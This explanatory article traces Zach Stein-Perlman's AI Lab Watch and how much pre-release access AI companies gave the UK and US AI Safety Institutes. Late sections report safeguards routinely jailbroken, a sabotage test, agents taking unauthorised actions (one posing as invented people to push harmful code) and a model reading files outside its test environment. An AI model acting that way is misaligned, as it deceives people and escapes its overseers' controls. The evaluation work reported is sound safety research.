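# Zach Stein-Perlman on pre-deployment access for the UK and US AI Safety Institutes

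## Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and government testing of unreleased models

Zach Stein-Perlman is a researcher who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that recorded what the leading AI companies were doing about extreme risks from their models. From 2024, the practices he tracked included pre-deployment access, in which a company lets an outside body test a model before its release. Two such bodies are the British and US governments' AI Safety Institutes, both founded in November 2023. Both look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable catastrophic harm, such as serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

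The companies test for the same abilities themselves, but they have a financial stake in the release, so an outside tester has less reason to hope for a clean result. If the test comes early enough, the company can still respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or delaying the release. The value of such a test depends on the kind of testing and on which version of the model the tester receives, and Stein-Perlman paid close attention to both.

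### A scorecard run by one person

Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation, and said he was its only member, though Michael Keenan had done most of the web development. He listed actions that a frontier company (one that builds the most capable models) could take to improve safety, then scored several companies against the list. His work on the government institutes relates to one item on that list, giving third parties access to models so that they could test for dangerous capabilities.

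Stein-Perlman relied on public information, which limited what his scores could measure. When a commenter on the launch post suggested that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic, he replied that he had the same impression, but that security quality was hard to capture with objective criteria and public sources. Access to models is hard to score for the same reason, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that shared a model with a tester in confidence from one that shared nothing.

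The scores rested on Stein-Perlman's judgment. According to an unofficial copy of the homepage, he weighted each criterion by its current importance for safety and by how much it revealed about a company, and he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". By then he had rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. Stein-Perlman (2025), *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, announced the new version in May 2025, and he said there that he mostly saw it as a collection of information. One reader asked why, in that case, the site displayed so many scores. He answered that they conveyed real information and were better than any substitute then available. Another reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant. That is a fair question, and it is one reason to put more weight on his notes about particular companies than on their totals.

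Two of Stein-Perlman's side projects relate more directly to outside testing. One was a page listing the companies' promises, which he announced in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* and kept separate from the scorecard. The other was a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about the tests companies run on their own models. When he introduced it in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he knew of almost no other analysis of this kind.

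In June 2025 he sharply criticized those company tests in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He wrote that the companies' models often scored well on tests of biological and cyber skills, and that the companies usually failed to explain why such results indicated safety. He also faulted their elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to perform as well as it can. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and he thought the companies published too little for readers to tell by how much. A tester with access to the model can at least try to get a higher score.

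In a notice on the copied homepage, Stein-Perlman wrote that he no longer maintained AI Lab Watch as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else. The month comes from that copy, but his own forum profile also lists the site as a previous occupation. It gives his current one as research for philanthropy concerned with the long-term future.

### The two institutes

The British institute began as a task force that the government set up in spring 2023 and modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May, and six months later he made the task force a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). It had £100 million in public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. The US AI Safety Institute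 (US AISI) began at the same time inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping its initials, and the US institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement between the two to test models jointly and share access to them.

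Neither institute began with the legal power to demand a model, and the British one depended on the companies' goodwill. TIME reported that the British government first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite requests from others. The government dropped the request, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

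The two sides settled on access to models running on the companies' own computers. This raised a new worry that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. So the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models.

Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not brought them to Parliament as of January 2025. The US institute also relied on voluntary agreements, which it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

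Tests by either institute can reveal dangers in a model, but they do not certify that it is safe. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as too young for that. If testers find no danger, the model may be harmless, or they may have missed something.

### Red-teaming and evaluation

Companies often reported that outside experts had examined a model before its release. Stein-Perlman wanted to know what the experts had done, because that description can cover two quite different activities.

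In external red-teaming, a company invites people who know a dangerous field, such as bioengineers, to try in an open-ended way to make the model behave dangerously. In external model evaluation, outside specialists in drawing out what a model can do bring prepared sets of tasks that they can run and score in much the same way on different models. Stein-Perlman wrote on the AI Lab Watch blog that a red-teamer spends roughly 10 hours with the model, while an evaluation team brings tests that took roughly 10,000 hours to develop. Besides UK AISI, he counted two non-profits, Apollo and METR (called ARC Evals until late 2023), as evaluators of this kind.

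The figures do not make an evaluation a thousand times as thorough. Ten hours is the time one person spends with one model, whereas the 10,000 hours are preparation, which a team does once and can reuse on later models. Still, the preparation matters a great deal when a release date is close. UK AISI designs and reviews its tests, and even drafts the report of results, before the model arrives, so that testing can start at once. It described a plan with three tiers:

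- automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting;
- closer work by hand, including some red-teaming, which takes one to two weeks and follows if the automated tests suggest a relevant jump in ability;
- full expert red-teaming, sometimes with experiments on how much the model helps human volunteers, which can take several weeks.

In the institute's experience, red-teaming gives deeper insight into a model than automated tests do but covers less ground, and testers usually try each scenario only once. Automated tests cover a lot of ground with little effort, but the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Neither method is simply better, so a good evaluator does some red-teaming too. This narrows Stein-Perlman's point, but a few experts with ten hours each still cannot replace a team that has both the prepared tests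 and the time to investigate the results.

The distinction also matters for the companies' promises. All the notable American developers had joined voluntary commitments at the White House that included external red-teaming in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A company could fully keep its red-teaming promise without giving any evaluator access to its models.

### Which version of the model the tester receives

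A public chatbot normally has two layers of protection. The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it may also run safety filters, which are separate systems that block harmful requests or answers. The company can remove either layer for a tester.

A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus might describe a laboratory culture that keeps dying and ask what has gone wrong.

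A tester using the public product will probably get a refusal or a blocked message. That shows that this wording failed for an ordinary user on this occasion, but not whether the model could identify what is wrong with the culture.

With the filters off, the question reaches the model and the tester sees its unscreened reply. If the model refuses, its training alone prevented the answer. If it answers, the tester learns that only the filters would keep that answer from a user.

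A helpful-only model hasn't been trained to refuse, so it tries to solve the problem, and a biologist can grade the attempt. This is the first version in which a bad answer is decent evidence that the model lacks the skill, though a capable model can still answer badly if the prompt is clumsy.

Fine-tuning access also lets the tester train the model. The tester might train it on solved laboratory problems and then ask about the dying culture again. A much better answer would show that a modest effort was enough to bring out the skill, and that someone else with the same access could do it too. The tester has to keep the training problems separate from the test problems, as UK AISI does, or the model will seem more capable than it is.

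Testers need not ask about a real pathogen at any of these levels. Irving told TIME that they can ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed advice on one can do the same for the other. This makes shallow access somewhat more useful than it first appears, since even the public product may answer a harmless question. But harmless questions measure only the model's skill, so testing its protections still requires sending the kind of request they are meant to stop.

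Testing a helpful-only model cannot replace testing the public version, because the first shows what the system could do without its safeguards and the second shows what those safeguards prevent. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing in both conditions and observes that companies and outside evaluators rarely do so. UK AISI asked for the version due for release, a helpful-only version, the ability to switch the safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. It also wanted technical discussions with the company's own testers before and during the work.

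Stein-Perlman asked for slightly less in his September 2024 post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*. He wanted companies to offer outside evaluators at least a helpful-only model with no filters, and he treated fine-tuning as a bonus. Companies have since met that minimum in some cases. For example, OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only versions for its work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

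### His claim

Stein-Perlman first made his main claim on the AI Lab Watch blog. He argued that before a frontier company releases a model, it should let outside specialists evaluate it for dangerous capabilities, giving them deeper access than users will get, and that in 2024 companies were hardly doing this. The only recent case he could find in public sources was Google DeepMind, which had given UK AISI a version with its safety training still in place.

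The first sentence is a view about what the companies should do, whatever they may have promised. The second describes their practice at one moment, and that practice has since changed. Many people believed that the companies had promised the British government early access around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Stein-Perlman wrote in the comments under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that he suspected the news outlet Politico, which had reported such a commitment, was wrong. That leaves three questions: what the companies promised, which models they shared and how much access they gave, and whether testing by outsiders before release should be standard practice.

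## Did the companies promise access at Bletchley?

The belief that AI companies promised the British government early access to their models comes mostly from ministers and officials. The companies said little about it publicly, and what they said was vague.

### The announcements of 2023

The first announcement came on 12 June 2023, five months before the summit. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Prime Minister Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". No later public claim was as specific about named companies, but "priority access" could mean access ahead of other customers to a model already on sale, and Sunak gave no date.

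A week later, The Next Web still found it unclear what the companies had pledged to share (*UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword*, 2023). Tech Monitor asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying it supported Sunak's work on safety and looked forward to collaborating, but it didn't mention access.

The summit followed on 1 and 2 November. On the second day, Sunak chaired a session on safety testing for a smaller group of friendly governments and companies. His government published the outcome as a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of a meeting. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Officials, however, spoke of nine companies.

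According to the statement, these companies and the governments present "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test for safety, and that governments have a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen before and after deployment. The statement does not commit any company to giving anyone access to a model.

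The passage on governments is also narrower than most later accounts suggest. It gives each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments where appropriate. Most of the listed companies are American, so on a literal reading the US government had the first responsibility for making sure their models were tested. Britain still had some claim to a role, because the statement did not change each government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models used in its country.

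Sunak described the outcome more boldly. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The second remark is closer to a promise of access, though later arguments mostly concern the first.

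The same day's press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, went further and called the agreement "historic". It quoted the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Both welcomed the new institute, but neither mentioned sharing a model before release. Even the short description on the statement's own web page, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), said that participants had "agreed to collaborate on testing", while the statement said only that they recognised collaboration was important. UKTN, in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), couldn't tell whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

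Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, within a week of the summit (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He told the MPs that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. When asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access, he said the statement from day two included an agreement to provide access consistent with such testing, but the statement contains no such agreement.

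Clifford called the arrangement non-binding and said that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered it in good faith. The access he described was also modest. He said governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it, such as a chatbot. He added that, as of November, the government was still negotiating detailed access agreements with the three companies from Sunak's June speech.

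On 13 December the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the same MPs, in the committee's second *Oral evidence* (2023), that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" at Bletchley to allow testing before deployment. She did not repeat the caution about reneging.

### The Politico article

On 19 April 2024 Politico reported that Sunak was struggling to put his "landmark" testing deal into practice. It said that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to a model before release. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without giving the institute access. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given access either, according to four people close to the matter.

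Two company figures spoke on the record. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said his company was working with the institute on how governments might do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said Meta dealt mainly with the US institute. In the remarks that circulated afterwards, neither man said whether his company had promised access.

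The MPs took the article seriously. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published that May, they asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and to give its reasons. They wrote that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but elsewhere in the report they wrote less cautiously of "promised" independent assessment. They also quoted Clifford's spoken account of the deal and, in a footnote, attributed his words to the summit statement, which does not contain them. Computer Weekly reported in *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* that it asked the department responsible whether it had tested every model the companies had agreed to share, and got no reply.

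### Was there a promise to break?

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, took Politico's report as evidence of a broken promise. In a heading in its newsletter of 1 May 2024, it accused the companies of failing to uphold their commitments to UK AISI. It argued in the same issue that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

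There is a decent case that the companies did promise access. Sunak, Clifford and Donelan all described an agreement to test models before release, two of them in evidence to Parliament. Clifford, who had helped to prepare the summit, told a parliamentary committee that all nine companies had signed up. If he had invented the promise, he would have risked the companies contradicting him.

But all three spoke for a government that wanted its summit to look like a success, and none quoted a company making the promise. Clifford had described an agreement about the next generation of models, which he said most industry observers expected in the summer of 2024. Claude 3 came out in March, so it is debatable whether it belonged to that generation. Politico described the OpenAI and Meta models as still to come, so by its account those two companies could still have shared them in time.

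Stein-Perlman doubted, based on the summit text, that the companies had made a specific promise. On the AI Lab Watch blog, he tentatively traced the claims in Politico and the government's press releases to the safety testing session, which he called "devoid of specific commitments". A user of the forum LessWrong who looked for the original text reached much the same view. None of the news stories the user found linked to the plan they described, and the official summary seemed worded to avoid pinning the companies down. The user also argued that companies have less reason to keep their promises if critics attack them for breaking ones they never made.

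The parliamentary record, which these forum discussions did not cite, supports Stein-Perlman's suspicion. When an MP pressed Clifford on access, he pointed to the session statement, and the committee later cited the same statement as the reference for his claim. The statement contains no promise of access. But misreading it can't explain every claim about access, because Sunak had announced access from three companies in June, before the statement existed, and by November officials were negotiating terms with those three.

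When commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged the Center for AI Safety newsletter, its author took a middle position. The author replied that the companies had very probably agreed, at least verbally, to work with governments on testing before release, and had probably violated the spirit of that deal, but accepted that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating specific written commitments. Another commenter suggested that the informal deal was only the safety testing session. The author granted that this was possible and that, if so, the companies had broken no agreement. The author then rewrote the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly.

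Stein-Perlman could not find the full text of Sunak's summit speech and knew of the remark about deepening access only from a news report. The published text confirms that Sunak made the remark, which strengthens the case for an informal deal. So does a LessWrong commenter's recollection of hearing from many people in AI policy that the companies had made such commitments. This is hearsay, but some of those people were at UK AISI, which was supposed to get access to the models.

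### Why did nobody deny it?

The best clue is that Clark and Clegg didn't deny that their companies had promised access. If a journalist accuses a company of breaking a promise it never made, the obvious reply is that it made no such promise. Clark and Clegg instead explained why testing was difficult or inconvenient. Several people in the forum discussions found this strange, and Stein-Perlman wrote that he was confused about why the companies had not clarified what they had committed to.

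Commenters offered some innocent explanations. The companies may have been negotiating their commitments with the institutes, which would make it hard to state those commitments publicly. They may also have been unwilling to embarrass a sitting prime minister. To correct Sunak without seeming to call him a liar, a company would have needed to write its own press release or find a very friendly journalist.

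Both explanations are plausible. Clifford's evidence somewhat supports the first, since he described the access agreements as "hugely complex" documents still under negotiation. Two of the three companies had also not answered in June 2023 when Tech Monitor asked a friendly question about how access would work, so the companies' later silence is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

It counts against the idea that the companies and the government had reached no understanding at all. A company that had agreed to nothing could easily have said so, at least after Politico made the accusation. A company that had told Sunak it would be glad to cooperate on testing, without agreeing which models or when, would have found it harder to respond, because both a flat denial and a confession would have been misleading. A loose understanding like this fits the evidence best. The companies may not have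 violated its spirit, since that also depends on what they were sharing in private.

One LessWrong commenter reported hearing privately, from people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the Politico article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. These contacts said it was hard to elaborate because information about unreleased models was secret. They did not clarify what the companies had committed to, so even if they were right about who was sharing models, their account doesn't show what any company had promised.

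This is anonymous and second-hand, and the official record neither confirms nor refutes it. In February, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced in *Third progress report* (2024) that testing before deployment had begun, which would be true whether one company was taking part or several. In May, Computer Weekly reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* that the institute declined to name the companies whose models it had tested.

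One LessWrong commenter argued that AI companies should dispel widespread myths about their own commitments. In this commenter's view, if a company knowingly lets people in government believe that it has promised them access to its models, they have a right to be disappointed when it later points out that it technically never said so, though not to accuse it of going back on its word. Another commenter asked why anyone should have to rebut things that other people make up, and proposed the weaker duty of not being deliberately vague in order to seem committed. The first commenter agreed that companies needn't dispel every random rumour.

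This belief came from official statements. The Prime Minister had announced it with the companies present, and a cabinet minister had repeated it to Parliament. The companies gained goodwill from the announcement, and would have lost some of it by briefly stating what they had and had not agreed to. They can fairly be criticised for not doing so, even if they had promised nothing specific.

### The written commitments at Seoul

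At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, six months after Bletchley, sixteen companies agreed to a written set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all the companies from the Bletchley session. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* described these as building on "groundbreaking agreements" at Bletchley. Each company committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state which risks it would treat as intolerable.

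The text is weak on outside testing. When companies assess a model's risks, they should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The external evaluators might be independent specialists, the company's home government or other bodies that government considers suitable. A separate clause requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks. A company could satisfy that clause by saying that none do. Even so, the argument over Bletchley had lacked such an explanation.

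The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that is the United States, so they could fully meet the commitments without giving the British institute access to any unreleased model.

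## Which models were tested before release

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that METR did not routinely have access to the companies' models before release, though many people in AI safety believed it did. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and he could find no sign of special access since. METR described its early tests on its homepage as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal access arrangements.

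He then went through the leading companies, and his entry for both OpenAI and Anthropic was "currently nothing". Anthropic's safety policy mentioned external audits only in early thoughts about a later and more dangerous class of model. OpenAI promised in its policy that independent parties would audit its scorecards of test results, which they could do without access to the model. OpenAI had also said in February 2023 that independent audits before release were important and that it would say more later that year. Stein-Perlman did not think it ever had, apart from mentioning METR's work on GPT-4.

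Google DeepMind had done a little more, sharing Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups it did not name, apparently including UK AISI. The testers received models with the safety training in place and could not fine-tune them. The safety filters also stayed on for 1.0 Ultra.

Stein-Perlman's post at first left out the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and he apologised and corrected the omission. According to Google's technical report, which he quoted in the comments, outside groups had used a February 2024 version of the model for several weeks and could turn its filters down or off. Some worked on it full-time and others for one to three days a week. This was better access than he had first credited Google with giving, although the model could still refuse requests.

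UK AISI itself confirmed very little. Its chair wrote in the institute's *Fourth progress report*, published on 20 May 2024, that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, but he named neither the model nor the company. In January 2025 three people told TIME that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said the test had found no significant new risks. So the claim that Stein-Perlman qualified with "apparently" was correct, at least for Gemini Ultra.

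### Anthropic and OpenAI start sharing

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it disclosed that UK AISI had tested a near-final version and shared the results with US AISI. METR had also taken a first look at how well the model could work autonomously. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure rare. As Hersey understood it, the institute had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If that is correct, OpenAI had not shared GPT-4o, which it released in May.

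In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman guessed that the institute had received "maximally shallow access", since Anthropic would have said so if the access had been deeper. Anthropic's report also described its techniques for getting around the model's refusals as internal. He thought such a test was better than nothing, but that users might later find abilities the testers had missed, because they would have much more time and newer techniques. He pointed out that Google had at least let its testers turn the filters off. His guess about Anthropic is plausible, because companies have good reason to advertise generous access, but it relies on what Anthropic didn't say.

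US AISI obtained its own access that summer through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced on 29 August. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive "major new models" from both companies before and after release. The announcement did not define "major" or specify which version of a model the institute would get. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

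In September Stein-Perlman compared the companies' testing again. He judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all doing poorly at sharing models with outside evaluators before release, and that DeepMind was the worst of the three. This is a little surprising, since he had used DeepMind as the good example in June and ranked it first for testing overall in the same September review. The most likely explanation is that its rivals had improved. By then Anthropic had shared a model with UK AISI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with the US institute.

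### The two joint tests

The agreements soon led to two joint tests by the British and American institutes. Each time, the institutes ran separate but complementary tests during a limited period of access, gave the company their findings before release, and published a summary some weeks later.

The first model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The upgraded model solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. It solved 36% of the UK institute's apprentice-level cyber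 tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model.

The results were less ambiguous when both institutes tested the safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers found they could routinely circumvent them. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint testing and adds that METR did an independent assessment.

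The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The comparison models were o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 solved 45% of the 40 public cyber challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, while the best comparison model solved 35%. But on the British institute's software engineering tasks, o1 scored 50%, against 67% for the best comparison model.

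Part of the reason may be that the institutes tested a faulty version. It had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so the testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

The British cyber scores are another reason to treat a single score from a short test as a rough measure of what a model can do. In the o1 test, the best comparison model solved 46% of the apprentice-level tasks. All four comparison models had also been run in the Sonnet test, on a set of challenges with the same description, and none had scored above 36%. NIST gives no reason for the increase, but chance and better elicitation by the institute are both plausible causes.

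The summaries also omit information Stein-Perlman would have wanted, including whether the testers had a helpful-only model and the biology results, which UK AISI withheld both times.

On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini. Stein-Perlman noticed that its safety report did not mention METR, Apollo or even US AISI. He called his notes "non-fact-checked" and said it might be too early to read much into the omission, since a report on the full o3 model could follow. He later added that o3-mini might not be much more powerful than o1. If so, it may not have counted as a major new model under the American agreement.

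### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google would not answer direct questions about whether it had given the model to either government's evaluators. The company published a short report 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a longer document that mentioned outside testers without naming them. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, later technical reports up to June didn't name them either.

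In an open letter released on 29 August by the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its international safety pledges. They asked for a timetable for future safety reports and a clear definition of deployment (Fortune, 2025). Google had defended the missing safety report for its March release by calling the release "experimental", although it gave all free users the model within days.

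Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also disclosed that UK AISI had received the model only after the release on 25 March. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other outside testers.

Some of these outsiders may have had decent access. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the deepest access Google gave any of them was to a May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off, and the longest access before a release lasted more than three weeks. But the May version came after the original was released in March, so this does not show whether anyone outside Google had tested the original.

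Stein-Perlman at first disliked the lawmakers' criticism. He argued that Google had not necessarily broken a commitment, since the pledge to report on a model's capabilities set no deadline, and that Meta and xAI were far worse at publishing test results. Someone replied that UK AISI had received no access before release and that Google had refused to say whether governments were involved. He then agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but added that perhaps he did not care much about those particular commitments.

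### Deeper access, then two refusals

Elsewhere, the British institute's access was improving. OpenAI gave it the helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025, and let it read the written reasoning of the system that monitors the models for safety. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, according to Burges Salmon. The American institute, by then renamed CAISI, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed those two within one business day.

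Anthropic also gave the British institute more access than it had in 2024. UK AISI's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes a November 2025 study that used a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute tested whether the model would sabotage safety research, and it could read the model's full reasoning. The list also includes cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 from spring 2026, but does not indicate whether the institute had either model before release.

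In 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, extending the access that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to in 2024. This was a big change for xAI, which Stein-Perlman had listed in September 2024 among the companies that seemed to be doing no dangerous-capability testing. The news site TokenFeed reported that the companies submit versions with reduced safeguards and that testing takes place in classified settings. If so, American testers can ask models questions that British testers had agreed not to enter on company computers. However, TokenFeed is a weaker source than NIST, and the details may differ between companies.

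Britain's access became less secure that September. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the form for general use, with safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 as the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners. UK AISI tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not give it the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to a Financial Times account cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

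Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before release. If Politico was right that Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 without giving the institute access, it was not the first time, though it may well be the first since the two began working together.

Anthropic's reasons for the refusal are unclear. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent posed as several invented people to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, which may explain the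 refusal, but Ticong treats the reason as an open question. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, but that isn't a sufficient explanation, because the institute had access to Mythos 5 under the same restriction.

An outside partner tested Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that the partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment, and describes the incident as low in severity.

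On 25 September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Three days later, the institute published results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it may have tested the model after release, as any customer could. OpenAI mentions external jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra, but such testing measures a model's protections more than its abilities.

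It is unclear whether either government tested the strongest models of late 2026 before their release. The table lists the main releases, with "unknown" where a test or its terms are unconfirmed.

| Model | Date | Outside tester | Depth of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Tested early 2023 | METR | Unknown | AI Lab Watch |
| Claude 2 | Tested early 2023 | METR | Unknown | AI Lab Watch |
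| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Early 2024 | UK AISI | Safety training and filters on | AI Lab Watch, TIME |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 version | Unnamed groups, apparently including UK AISI | Safety training on, filters optional | AI Lab Watch |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | UK AISI, METR | Probably shallow | *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | UK AISI, US AISI, METR | Safeguards on in some tests, otherwise unknown | NIST, Anthropic |
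| o1 | December 2024 | UK AISI, US AISI | Unknown | NIST |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | None named | Unknown | Stein-Perlman |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | UK AISI only after release; others unknown | Filters off for a May version | TIME, Future of Life Institute |
| ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI for ChatGPT Agent | Helpful-only for UK AISI | Burges Salmon |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot with full reasoning | UK AISI |
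| Gemini 3 | Late 2025 | UK AISI, according to a question in Parliament | Unknown | Narayan |
| Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | UK AISI, perhaps after release | Unknown | UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber safeguards off in at least one test, perhaps after release | Ticong |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | An unnamed partner, not UK AISI | Unknown | Ticong, Anthropic |
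| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Unnamed jailbreak testers; UK AISI, perhaps after release | Unknown | OpenAI, UK AISI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Gemini 4 | Late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

### Tests the public cannot see

The entry for Gemini 3 is based on a parliamentary question from January 2026. The questioner assumed that Google DeepMind had shared the model with UK AISI before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. In the written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or had access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He said the institute aimed to publish results where possible.

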